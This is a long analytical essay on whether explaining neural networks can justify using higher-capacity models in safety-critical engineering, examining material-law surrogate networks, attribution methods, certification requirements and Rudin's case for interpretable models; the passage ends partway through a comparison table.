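# Can Explainability Justify Using More Powerful Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Engineering?

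## What has to be shown before a neural network is trusted with safety

Some engineers argue that they can use a more powerful neural network with confidence if they can explain its architecture and learned parameters. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are close to the answers in a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which matters much more in a safety-critical system than in a film recommender. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as an aircraft's landing aid or the controller of a chemical plant.

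In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mechanics*, Koeppe, Selzer and colleagues (2021) made the claim in nearly those words about networks that predict how materials behave. *Explainable AI* (2026) extends the idea to certification. It likens explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because an explanation shows why the model behaves as it does, while test scores show how well it has done on past data.

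"More powerful" here means higher capacity, which is the range of functions a network can represent. Capacity grows with the network's size and flexibility. A cautious engineer would limit it by keeping the network small, while advocates of explainability offer explanations as evidence for allowing a larger one.

### Why engineers have preferred small models

Mechanics gives a clear example of a small model. A constitutive model is a rule that gives a material's stress from its deformation and, for some materials, its history. One of the simplest is the Neo-Hooke law for elastic materials that stretch a long way:

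τ = μ(λ² − 1/λ)

Here τ is the stress, λ is the stretched length divided by the original length, and μ is a stiffness. The law's only parameter is μ, which an engineer can measure in a pull test, compare with published values and reject if it is negative. Koeppe and colleagues ran an automatic search for the network that best reproduced this law. The best network had five hidden layers of 112 units each, which gives it about 51,000 parameters, none of which is a stiffness. The Neo-Hooke law was only a test case and doesn't need a network, but the contrast is the same for materials that have no simple law.

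A model with fewer parameters is also less able to fit accidental patterns in its data. Koeppe and colleagues recall that Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two equally accurate models, became almost a dogma among engineers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar habit across the sciences, where researchers have often kept linear models even though they predict less well. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the risk of fitting accidental patterns, since very large networks often predict well on data held back from training. Testing on held-back data can reveal that a network has merely memorised noise, but not that it relies on an accidental pattern present in both the training and test data.

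A model with that fault is called a Clever Hans predictor because it gives correct answers by using a cue that will not be reliable in service. The name comes from a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that the horse was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and failed when it could not see a face. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same fault in an image classifier, not a neural network, that scored well at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its dataset carried a source tag in one corner, and the classifier depended on the tag. Cutting out the tag stopped it from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

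There is also a practical reason to prefer small models, because certifiers already know how to check conventional code. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) single out two established checks. Requirement-to-code traceability lets a reviewer point to the lines that implement each requirement. Modified condition/decision coverage requires enough tests to show that every condition in every if-then decision can change the outcome by itself. Neither transfers well to a neural network. If the units use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the network contains no if-then branch, so a single test meets the coverage criterion but proves almost nothing. If they use the common rectifier, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, every unit is a branch, and just forty units have 2⁴⁰ on-off combinations, about a trillion.

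Engineers accept all this because higher-capacity networks can do more. *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) points out that deeper networks can take in raw images and speech, where older methods needed a person to choose the features first. In mechanics, *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates* (2025) describes networks that learn complicated, history-dependent material behaviour directly from data, but their parameters often number in the millions and are hard to interpret physically.

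Cheng and colleagues measured how long it takes to verify networks of different sizes. They trained several versions of a network that suggests lane changes on a highway, all on the same data, and then used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. For each version, they looked for the highest speed at which the network could suggest moving left while another vehicle was there. With four layers of 10 units, the software found this worst case in 5.4 seconds. With 50 units per layer it took 13,351 seconds, nearly four hours. With 60 it ran out of time, though it could still prove in about three hours that the speed never exceeded 3 metres per second. Verification time did not rise steadily with size, since the 25-unit version took less time than the 20-unit one. The worst cases also varied irregularly, from 0.47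 metres per second at 20 units per layer to 2.11 at 25, and because the networks shared the same training data, an engineer could not have used that data to tell which one was safe.

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, a standard that neural networks would also have to meet. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that held-out data alone cannot support an assurance case of that kind. To show such a rate by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. Conventional software does not need that much testing, partly because reviewers can also inspect how it was built. For networks, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports a mismatch between the repeated, data-driven cycles of training and the phase-by-phase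 documentation required by DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

Explanation is one possible way to fill the gap. Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing requirement-to-code traceability with a link from each unit in the network to the conditions that activate it. They found that the techniques of the time could only partly do this.

### What counts as an explanation

Some models, such as the Neo-Hooke law, are interpretable by design. They need no separate explanation because a person can read and check their structure. For a trained network, researchers usually rely on a post hoc explanation, a description of the network's behaviour produced by a separate method after training.

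The most common kind is attribution, which gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. For images, software draws the scores as a heatmap. How a method defines "contribution" makes a difference even for a function small enough to work out by hand. Take

f(x, y) = 3x + xy

at the point x = 2, y = 4, where the output is 6 + 8 = 14.

The gradient-times-input method multiplies each input by the slope of the function in that input's direction. The slope in x is 3 + y = 7, so x scores 2 × 7 = 14. The slope in y is x = 2, so y scores 4 × 2 = 8. The scores add up to 22, which is 8 more than the output of 14, because the shared term xy is counted in full for both inputs.

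Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. They need a baseline, a set of reference values that stand for absent inputs. In the version that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, an absent input takes its baseline value. The method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. From a baseline of zero, switching on x first raises the output from 0 to 6, and y then raises it from 6 to 14. In the other order, y changes nothing and x raises the output from 0 to 14. So x scores (6 + 14)/2 = 10 and y scores (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

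*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. For each input feature, the method adds up the slopes of the network's output along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the total by the feature's change from its baseline value. The scores always sum to the difference between the network's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline.

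| Method | Score for x | Score for y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The last two rows agree because xy is such a simple interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) works through x + xy², where Shapley values split the shared term equally, while integrated gradients give a third of it to x and two thirds to y. The scores also depend on the baseline, the value at which an input counts as "absent". If the baseline is 0 for y but 2 for x, then in the first function x scores 0 and y scores 8, which reverses their ranking.

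These numbers are all arithmetically correct, but each measures something slightly different because it rests on different assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. An engineer who receives the scores without the method and the baseline does not know what they measure. Attribution methods can also fail in worse ways, by giving scores that have little to do with the network.

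Hidden-state analysis instead studies the network's internal activations, for example by comparing them with known physical quantities. If an activation rises and falls with the permanent strain in a metal, that is some evidence that the network has learned to represent that strain.

### Who needs the explanation

A developer wants to find faults before release and can retrain the network if one turns up. Slow, technical explanations don't hinder this work much, and a false alarm only wastes time. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), an interview study in industry, distinguishes the people who build models from "model breakers", colleagues outside the building team who look for problems. Both groups count as developers here.

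A certifier usually judges a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A heatmap of one image is of little help because the certifier has to know whether a statement about the network holds for every input it will receive in service, and how anyone could tell if it did not.

An operator, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, must accept or override a single output, perhaps within seconds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its guidance on machine learning, distinguishes "operational explainability" for crews, controllers and maintenance engineers from the explainability that makes a model understandable during development and after an incident. It lists timeliness among the qualities operational explainability should have. More detail can make an operational explanation worse because it takes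 up the user's attention.

The balance between these users may shift toward the developer and the certifier. The third issue of EASA's guidance, open for comment until August 2026 (EASA, 2026), covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. When nobody is there to override an output, an explanation can contribute to safety only through the developer and the certifier.

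### The four links in the claim

The step from "we can explain this network" to "we may use a larger one" depends on four things:

1. The explanation is true of the network.
2. What it reveals bears on failure in service.
3. The people who receive it make better decisions.
4. All of this still holds at higher capacity.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They expect perfect faithfulness to be impossible, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. Instead, they ask whether a method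 is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. This is a sensible standard for safety work, but someone still has to decide how much faithfulness is enough. Researchers also have to measure faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

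A faithful explanation of one output can still miss a failure at another input. The Shapley scores of 10 and 4 are exactly right for f at x = 2, y = 4 from a zero baseline, but they don't show what happens at x = 200. Explanations of individual outputs cover only the inputs that somebody chose to examine, and a dangerous failure may lie in a rare input that nobody thought of. People can also overlook a fault in the explanations they do have. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which was usually plain sky blue. They missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye and found it only after software grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

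Whether an explanation improves users' decisions is a separate question from whether it faithfully describes how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though the highlighting would not show how the system reached its answers. A successful trial with users therefore does not establish that an explanation is faithful, and a faithful explanation may not help users.

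Asking users whether they trust the system is not enough either. Trust is an attitude, which the standard definition quoted in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes as the belief that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) stresses that the two do not always match, because workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect what people do. An explanation that reveals a malfunction should lower trust, as EASA's guidance also observes.

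Safety calls for appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. Suppose a system gives 100 outputs, of which 90 are right. One operator accepts them all. Another overrides nine of the ten wrong outputs and, by mistake, nine of the right ones. Both handle 90 cases correctly, but the first accepts ten errors and the second only one. If a needless override means a delayed landing and an accepted error means a collision, the second operator is safer despite having the same score. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured reliance in this more detailed way and found 22. Twenty of them used novices, which is a weak basis for predictions about pilots or plant operators.

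Higher capacity makes each of these conditions harder to meet. The highway network that Cheng and colleagues tested has 84 inputs, so an attribution method returns 84 scores for each output whether the network has 40 hidden units or 240, even though the larger network does more computation. The scores may still be faithful and useful for the larger network, but success with the smaller one does not establish that, and the case for using more capacity depends on it.

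## The case that an explained network may be larger

Mechanics is a good field for testing the argument for explained networks, because researchers often already know the rule a network should learn and can look for it inside the trained network. Koeppe and colleagues did this for three textbook materials in a 2021 preprint, which they published in revised form in 2022. They base their claim about more powerful networks on the results.

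### A simple rule in a large network

The usual preference for small models is based on parameter counts, but Koeppe and colleagues object that deep learning has made "simple" an ambiguous word. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and passes a memory from each step to the next, applies the same weights at every step. It therefore needs no more parameters for ten thousand steps than for ten. Sharing weights assumes that the material obeys the same rule at every moment, and an engineer can judge that assumption without inspecting the weights.

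Designers of physics-informed networks go further and build known mechanics into the network or its training, for instance by penalising outputs that violate a balance equation. Koeppe and colleagues say this approach makes larger networks feasible because engineers can explain the assumptions behind the design. The approach does not explain what the network learned within those assumptions, so the researchers tried to explain that too.

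The strongest form of the argument is that Occam's razor should apply much more to the rule a network computes than to the number of weights it uses. Suppose a network has tens of thousands of parameters, but its entire memory reduces to one quantity that behaves like a variable in an accepted material law. That network is simple in operation, and an engineer who rejects it for its size may lose accuracy and gain nothing. A small model that is too inflexible to fit the material's behavior gives wrong stresses, however easy it is to read. Some materials are also hard to describe with a small model. Koeppe and colleagues mention viscoelastic materials loaded at widely different speeds, for which even conventional models need many internal variables.

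### Three materials and an automated search

All three materials were one-dimensional, like a bar pulled or pushed along its length. One followed the Neo-Hooke law, in which stress depends only on the current stretch. In the other two, stress also depends on the material's history.

The plastic material behaves like an idealised metal. Its stress is

σ = E(ε − εᵖ)

where σ is the stress, ε is the strain (the change in length divided by the original length), E is the stiffness, and εᵖ is the plastic strain, the part of the deformation that remains after unloading. Koeppe and colleagues set E to 1 and the yield stress to 0.6, in dimensionless units chosen for convenience. The stress can never exceed 0.6 in either direction, and the plastic strain takes up the excess. If someone pulls the bar to a strain of 1, the stress climbs to 0.6 and stays there while the plastic strain grows to 0.4. If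 they then push the bar back to its original length, the stress is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which is compression. A bar that nobody had loaded would have no stress at the same length. A model of this material therefore has to keep track of the plastic strain, which engineers call a history variable.

The viscoelastic material creeps under a constant load. It behaves like a spring in parallel with a branch that has a second spring in series with a damper, so its total stress is σ = Eε + σ₁, where σ₁ is the stress in the damped branch. At constant strain, σ₁ decays exponentially. The material's three parameters are the two stiffnesses and the decay time.

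For each material, Koeppe and colleagues used the known law to generate 10,000 artificial loading sequences. Each sequence had 10,000 steps and five phases of loading and unloading between random values. They used 70 per cent of the sequences for training, 15 per cent for choosing between networks and 15 per cent for testing.

They used a search algorithm called Hyperband to choose the network. For the two materials with memory, it could choose from 9,600 combinations of 32 layer widths, five depths, five learning rates, three batch sizes and four kinds of recurrent cell. Hyperband trains many randomly chosen combinations for a short time, keeps a little over a quarter of them, trains those for longer and cuts again. It repeats this process with different trade-offs between the number of candidates and the training each one gets. No candidate was trained for more than 51 passes through the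 data, and the winner was then trained for 301.

| Material | Parameters in the law | Winning network | Parameters in the network (approx.) | Mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-Hooke | 1 | Five layers of 112 units | 51,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plastic | 2 | Four LSTM layers of 52 units | 77,000 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Viscoelastic | 3 | Three GRU layers of 120 units | 218,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

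An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer is a common kind of recurrent layer. With n units and m inputs it has 4[n(n + m) + n] parameters, because it computes four weighted sums for each unit. A layer with 52 units and one input therefore has 11,232 parameters, and the output layer adds 106. The preprint describes the plastic network as a single LSTM of this size, with about 11,300 parameters in total. The published article describes four LSTMs, which would have about 77,000. The larger figure is probably right, since the preprint also analyses the states of "all four LSTMs". In either case, the network has thousands of parameters for each parameter in the law.

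Koeppe and colleagues describe the test errors as approaching machine precision, which is about seven digits for the arithmetic they used. But these are squared errors. The square root of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ is 0.0066, or about 1 per cent of the yield stress. That is closer to two digits of precision than to seven, though it is accurate enough for many purposes.

### Reading the network's memory

Each LSTM unit stores a number called its cell state. At every step, the unit multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a new contribution. The four layers of 52 units have 208 cell states at each of the 10,000 steps. These states may encode plastic strain, but the encoding could be spread over many units.

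Koeppe and colleagues looked for it with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a large set of numbers. The method subtracts each unit's average, then finds the weighted combination of units that varies most over time, called the first principal component. Each later component is the combination that varies most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Suppose one unit always holds 2p and another holds −p, where p is the plastic strain. Plotted against each other, the two states lie on a straight line. The position along that line is √5 × p, so one component summarises both units. The component's sign is arbitrary because a line can run in either direction.

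They did not use attribution because many attribution methods trace the size of an output through the network to its inputs. This suits a classifier, where a positive output means the network has assigned the input to a class. In mechanics, an output of zero is as meaningful as any other, and in a balance equation it is the goal, so tracing the size of the output misses part of what the network has to get right.

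In the plastic network, the first component followed the plastic strain with its sign reversed, which the output layer can easily correct. The second and third components contributed nothing. In the viscoelastic network, the first component followed a modified exponential curve, the general shape of the exact mathematical solution, rather than the branch stress σ₁. Koeppe and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned something closer to the exact solution than the step-by-step numerical scheme that generated its training data. They concluded from the accuracy and the explanations that they could rule out Clever Hans predictors.

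### How much the plastic strain result proves

The plastic network was almost bound to contain the plastic strain, because Koeppe and colleagues trained it to output both the stress and the plastic strain. The output layer only takes weighted sums, so to get the right answer, the last recurrent layer had to carry the plastic strain in a form that a weighted sum could extract. Koeppe and colleagues correctly point out that nobody trained the cell states directly to match the plastic strain, but training the output was enough to put the information there.

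Even without that second output, the finding would prove little. With E equal to 1, the material law rearranges to εᵖ = ε − σ. For any network that correctly predicts stress from strain, the plastic strain is therefore just the input minus the output, however the network arrived at the stress. The same goes for the viscoelastic material, where σ₁ = σ − ε.

The analysis does add one finding, that plastic strain seemed to dominate the memory. But in this material the total strain and the plastic strain can never differ by more than 0.6, while the random loads had a standard deviation of 1. A component that followed the total strain could therefore look much like one that followed the plastic strain over large parts of a plot. The two separate clearly only when the material unloads elastically, because the total strain then changes while the plastic strain stays constant. Koeppe and colleagues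 compared the curves for one randomly chosen sequence out of 1,500 in the test set. A correlation with plastic strain over all 1,500, compared with the correlation with total strain, would have been much stronger evidence.

A correlation would still not show that the network uses the component to compute the stress. Under the law, adding a small amount δ to the stored plastic strain should lower the stress by exactly Eδ. Koeppe and colleagues observed the states without changing them, so they did not test this.

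The viscoelastic result raises a different problem, which is that it is hard to say what plot would have counted against the network. They said the sign of success would be cell states that resembled the known evolution of the history variables. When the state followed the plastic strain, they counted that as understanding, and when it did not follow the branch stress, as the discovery of a more general solution. They may be right about the second. But under a constant load the correct output of this material is an exponential curve, so a state that only followed the output would look exponential too.

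This matters for the claim about Clever Hans predictors. Koeppe and colleagues note that a network's ability to generalise to new data is independent of whether it has learned correct physical assumptions. The low test errors therefore cannot rule out such predictors, and that evidence has to come from the explanations. One plotted sequence per material, showing a quantity that any accurate network would contain, is not enough to rule them out.

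The broader claim was that engineers can explain both the architecture and the learned parameters. The Hyperband search explains the architecture only by showing that it had the lowest error of those tried. The component analysis describes the cell states, which are activations, and does not examine the weights. It also needs a recurrent network, so the Neo-Hooke network was not explained.

None of these materials needed a large network, either. Koeppe and colleagues say that an expert could have reached similar results with considerably smaller networks, and they call limiting capacity one of the most important steps toward robust performance. They reasonably kept the oversized networks as a harder test of the explanation method. But they did not compare explanations across networks of different sizes, and they had no task at which a small network failed and a large one succeeded. Their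 experiments therefore do not test their argument that explaining a network can justify making it larger.

### Attributions that repeat the prediction

Other researchers have taken up similar methods. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Integrated Gradients Explanation for Predicting the Hysteresis Behavior* uses Hyperband to choose recurrent networks for shape memory alloys and then explains them with integrated gradients. The closest follow-up is *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, in which Pati and Mallikarjunaiah add attribution methods to the analysis of hidden states. They trained networks on artificial data from three more complex material laws and concluded that the networks had learned the underlying mechanisms, not just fitted curves.

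Their rubber-like material follows the Mooney–Rivlin law, which has two stiffness constants, C₁ and C₂. The network has four layers of 128 units, but only one input, the stretch λ, and one output, the stress f(λ). They applied integrated gradients with a baseline of λ₀ = 1, which is unstretched rubber. The score is

(λ − λ₀) ∫₀¹ f′(λ₀ + α(λ − λ₀)) dα

where f′ is the slope of the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual stretch. Now write u for λ₀ + α(λ − λ₀). Then du = (λ − λ₀) dα, and the score becomes the integral of f′(u) from λ₀ to λ, which is

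f(λ) − f(λ₀)

Unstretched rubber has no stress, so f(λ₀) is close to zero in any accurate network, and the score is just the predicted stress. Integrated gradients always divide the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the baseline among the inputs, so a single input receives all of it. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah plot the scores, observe that they follow the stress curve and take this as confirmation that the network is physically consistent. A network that had memorised the curve point by point would pass this test equally well.

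They also used the gradient-times-input method, which here gives λf′(λ). This does contain new information. The slope f′ is the material's stiffness, and a network could match the stresses closely while its slope wobbled. They report a correlation of 0.97 with the stiffness from the law, and a sensitivity that rises steadily with stretch. But the law as they print it is

σ = 2(C₁ + C₂/λ)(λ − 1/λ²)

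and its slope is 2(C₁ + 2C₁/λ³ + 3C₂/λ⁴), which falls as the stretch grows. Multiplying by λ does not rescue the result, since over the range they tested that product falls too. The cause may be a misprint. The usual formula for this kind of stress has λ² − 1/λ in the second bracket, as the Neo-Hooke law does, and with that change the product can rise. A reader cannot tell from the paper which formula generated the data.

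Several other figures for this network conflict:

- **Residuals.** The paper gives a mean squared error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ and also puts every residual within 10⁻⁶. If the residuals were that small, the mean squared error could be at most 10⁻¹².
- **Mean absolute error.** The reported value is 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. A mean squared error cannot exceed the mean absolute error multiplied by the largest single error, so at least one error would have to be about 8.4. The paper scales its variables to lie between 0 and 1.
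- **Material constants.** Pati and Mallikarjunaiah fitted the Mooney–Rivlin law to the network's predictions and obtained C₁ = 0.329 and C₂ = 0.0923, which they describe as close to the true values. They had drawn both constants at random from between 0.2 and 1.0, so no material in the data had a C₂ that low. The scaling might account for it, but then the fitted numbers are not the material's own constants.

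If C₁ and C₂ vary randomly from one sample to the next, the same stretch has many correct stresses, and a network that receives only the stretch cannot determine which one applies to a given sample. It could learn an average curve at best, and its errors would be far larger than any in the paper.

For a plastic material, they trained an LSTM of 64 units and calculated Shapley values for its inputs. Plastic strain accounted for 68 per cent of the total and current strain for 32 per cent. They read this as evidence that the network had learned to remember the material's loading history. However, their feature list includes the plastic strain from the previous step as an input. A network that receives this history variable has little need to remember it, and in service another model would have to supply it. The 68 per cent also doesn't match anything obvious in the material law. In σ = E(ε −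 εᵖ) the two strains have equal and opposite weight, so for that formula the split would depend on how widely each strain varies in the data.

Principal component analysis of the same network showed that its hidden state traces closed loops under cyclic loading. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah relate these loops to the backstress, a history variable in the material law that shifts the yield limits as the plastic strain changes. But any state that repeats with the load will trace a closed loop, whether or not it represents the backstress.

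The paper assigns a role to each of the three GRU layers in its viscoelastic network: immediate response, intermediate relaxation and long-term memory. The main evidence is a measure of how fast information fades in each layer, with values of −11.93, −12.09 and −11.89, which the paper labels fast, moderate and slow. These values are nearly equal, and the steepest belongs to the layer labelled moderate. The first principal component accounts for 99.8, 81.1 and 81.9 per cent of the variation in the text but 76, 41 and 63 per cent in the summary table.

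The networks may still have been good models, but this shows how easily an explanation can be accepted when it looks the way a specialist expects. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah say they used only noise-free artificial data and loading in one direction, and they call for tests on experimental data. A certifier who received such evidence would also want to know whether each plot would have looked different if the network had learned the wrong thing, and the plot of integrated gradients with one input would not have.

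### A fault that depends on step size

Engineers use constitutive models mostly inside finite element programs, which divide a structure into small pieces, apply the load in small steps, and use the model to calculate the stress in every piece at each step. The program often sets the step size, which can vary by orders of magnitude within one calculation. For a material whose response does not depend on loading speed, pulling a bar to a given strain should produce the same stress whether the calculation takes a hundred steps or ten thousand.

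Recurrent networks can fail this requirement, which Bonatti and Mohr named self-consistency in 2022. Wu and Noels (2024), in *Self-consistency Reinforced minimal Gated Recurrent Unit for surrogate modeling*, recount Bonatti and Mohr's finding that a network trained on moderate strain steps may be "totally wrong" on tiny ones. Some solvers always take tiny steps. Others shrink their steps when the response becomes highly nonlinear, as it does when a material is damaged or about to fail, which is when a safety engineer most needs the right answer.

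The fault comes from the way these networks update their memory. In a GRU, the new state is a mixture:

new state = (1 − f) × old state + f × candidate state

The design does not force f to shrink when the strain step shrinks. Suppose f is 0.1, so that one step keeps 90 per cent of the old state. If the solver divides that step into ten smaller ones and f stays at 0.1, the network keeps only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, even though the total deformation is the same. The network can learn to adjust f, but only for step sizes like those in the training data.

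Bonatti and Mohr designed a cell that keeps a share exp(−sf) of the old state, where s is the size of the strain step. If f stays the same, ten steps of size s/10 keep [exp(−sf/10)]¹⁰ = exp(−sf), the same share as one step of size s. Heidenreich, Meyer and Mohr (2025), in *Extended Minimal State Cells (EMSC)*, extend the idea to materials whose behavior depends on speed and temperature. *Incremental Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Modeling of Path-dependent Material Behavior* (2023) instead presents a model whose average error falls steadily as the strain steps get smaller.

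Mixing step sizes in the training data is an easier remedy, but *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that it protects a network only within the range of step sizes it was trained on. The paper's solution is to update the memory only when the strain has changed by a set minimum since the last update, whatever step size the solver uses.

Two recent studies show how easily the fault can go unnoticed in networks that predict when a stretched metal sheet will start to thin in a narrow band, shortly before it tears. Yatkin, Kõrgesaar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-consistent recurrent neural network for path dependent deformation*, trained a GRU on strain paths of 400 steps. On new paths of 400 steps, it was more accurate than the self-consistent network they had designed. When they divided the same paths into as many as 100,000 steps,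 the GRU's predictions drifted away from the correct failure points, and an LSTM did even worse.

In *Embedding Consistent Recurrent Neural Networks in Finite Element Simulations*, Yatkın, Kõrgesaar and Kurban (2026) repeated the comparison with a simpler recurrent network of 256 units. On held-out 400-step paths, this network accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in damage. Its predictions also drifted when they divided a path into more steps, and they judged it unfit for a solver. They then put a self-consistent network into a commercial finite element program. When they increased the number of steps on one path from 400 to 200,000, the network's predicted failure point moved only from 66 to 65 per cent of the way along the path.

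Although the self-consistent network was more stable, it was less accurate than the ordinary one on more complicated paths. At the original 400 steps, its mean squared error on those paths was 0.0122, against 0.0017 for the ordinary network. The two networks also took different inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule. In the earlier study, the self-consistent cell's predicted damage kept rising after unloading, when it should have stayed constant.

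This kind of fault resembles a Clever Hans fault because the network depends on a regularity in its training data that will not hold in service. Koeppe and colleagues' networks could have it, and their test errors could not have revealed it, because all their training and test sequences had 10,000 steps. Two features of their design may help. The loads followed ramps of different shapes and heights, so the strain steps varied in size. The networks also received the total strain, and *Thermodynamically Consistent Machine-Learned Internal State Variable Approach for Data-Driven Modeling* (2022) found that such networks are less sensitive to step size than networks that receive only the change in strain, because the inputs stay within the range seen in training. But Yatkin and colleagues' GRU also received total strain and still drifted.

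The component analysis would not have resolved the question either. The first component could follow the plastic strain closely at 10,000 steps and still drift from it at 100,000. Repeating the analysis at several step sizes might reveal the drift. Comparing the predicted stresses with the known law at those step sizes would too, and it is simpler and requires no explanation of the network. *History-Aware Neural Operator* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with models trained on loading cycles of 100 steps and tested on cycles of 60 to 150. An engineer has to know that step size matters before running either check, and a plot made at one step size would not show that.

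### What the position can still claim

Comparing a network's memory with known physics is still worth doing because it takes little effort, and a mismatch can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the test error. For example, an engineer might find that the main component of an accurate network's memory follows the number of steps since the start.

The check could also be much stricter. Researchers could train the network on stress alone, measure the match over the whole test set, vary the step size and say in advance what result would count as a failure. They could then repeat this with networks of increasing size. If the match persisted and the larger networks predicted something that the smaller ones could not, that would be direct evidence for the claim about capacity.

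The other use is finding new material laws, which Koeppe and colleagues present as the eventual aim. A laboratory could train a network on measurements of a new material, extract the main components of its memory and look for an equation that describes them. The exponential curve in the viscoelastic network shows the kind of pattern that might suggest such an equation. The standard of evidence can be lower than in a safety case, because a wrong equation wastes some experiments but endangers nobody. If the equation holds up, the engineer has a law with a few measurable parameters and can use it in the safety-critical system instead of the large network.

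## The case for models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. Rudin is a computer scientist who has worked on medicine, criminal justice and power grids.

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original network. If the simpler model matched the network for every input, nobody would need the network. Any explanation that is simpler than the network must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

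A model built to explain another may imitate its outputs well but work differently inside. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Race correlates with both, so an explanation model could imitate the original fairly well with a rule based on race, although the original never uses race. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

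This argument works well against a simplified copy offered as a full account of a network. It is weaker against partial statements such as "the output never exceeds 3 metres per second", which can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about the network. An engineer may also accept an imperfect copy if its error has a known limit. For example, if a formula stays within 1 per cent of the stress the network predicts everywhere, the safety margin can absorb the difference. Rudin's 90 per cent example is different because it concerns classification, where an answer is either right or wrong.

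### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, though many researchers assume they are. The argument applies particularly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for a cable's age and past repairs.

Rudin explains why a simple model can often match a complex one using the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Suppose an engineer measures a spring with errors of 2 per cent. Many curves pass within 2 per cent of the points, and one of them may be a straight line. With errors of 0.01 per cent, the straight line may no longer fit. A large and varied set probably includes something close to a simple model, but a small set may contain no simple models, and choosing one would then reduce accuracy. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, but this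 is a theory and doesn't guarantee a large set for any particular task.

A simple model may also be hard to find. For lists of if-then rules, Rudin's group searches for the list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Such searches can take impractically long, though specialised software solved one real case in under a minute.

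Rudin reports several comparisons:

| Task | Readable model | Compared with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting power-grid failures in New York | Sparse model with meaningful features | Other algorithms on the same fixed dataset | At most 1 per cent |
| Predicting re-arrest within two years | Three if-then rules | COMPAS, a commercial score with over 130 inputs | Similar error rates |
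| Predicting credit default | Sum of separate effects | Black-box models with explanations | None |
| Recognising birds in photographs | Network that compares image parts with stored examples | The networks it was built from | Roughly none |

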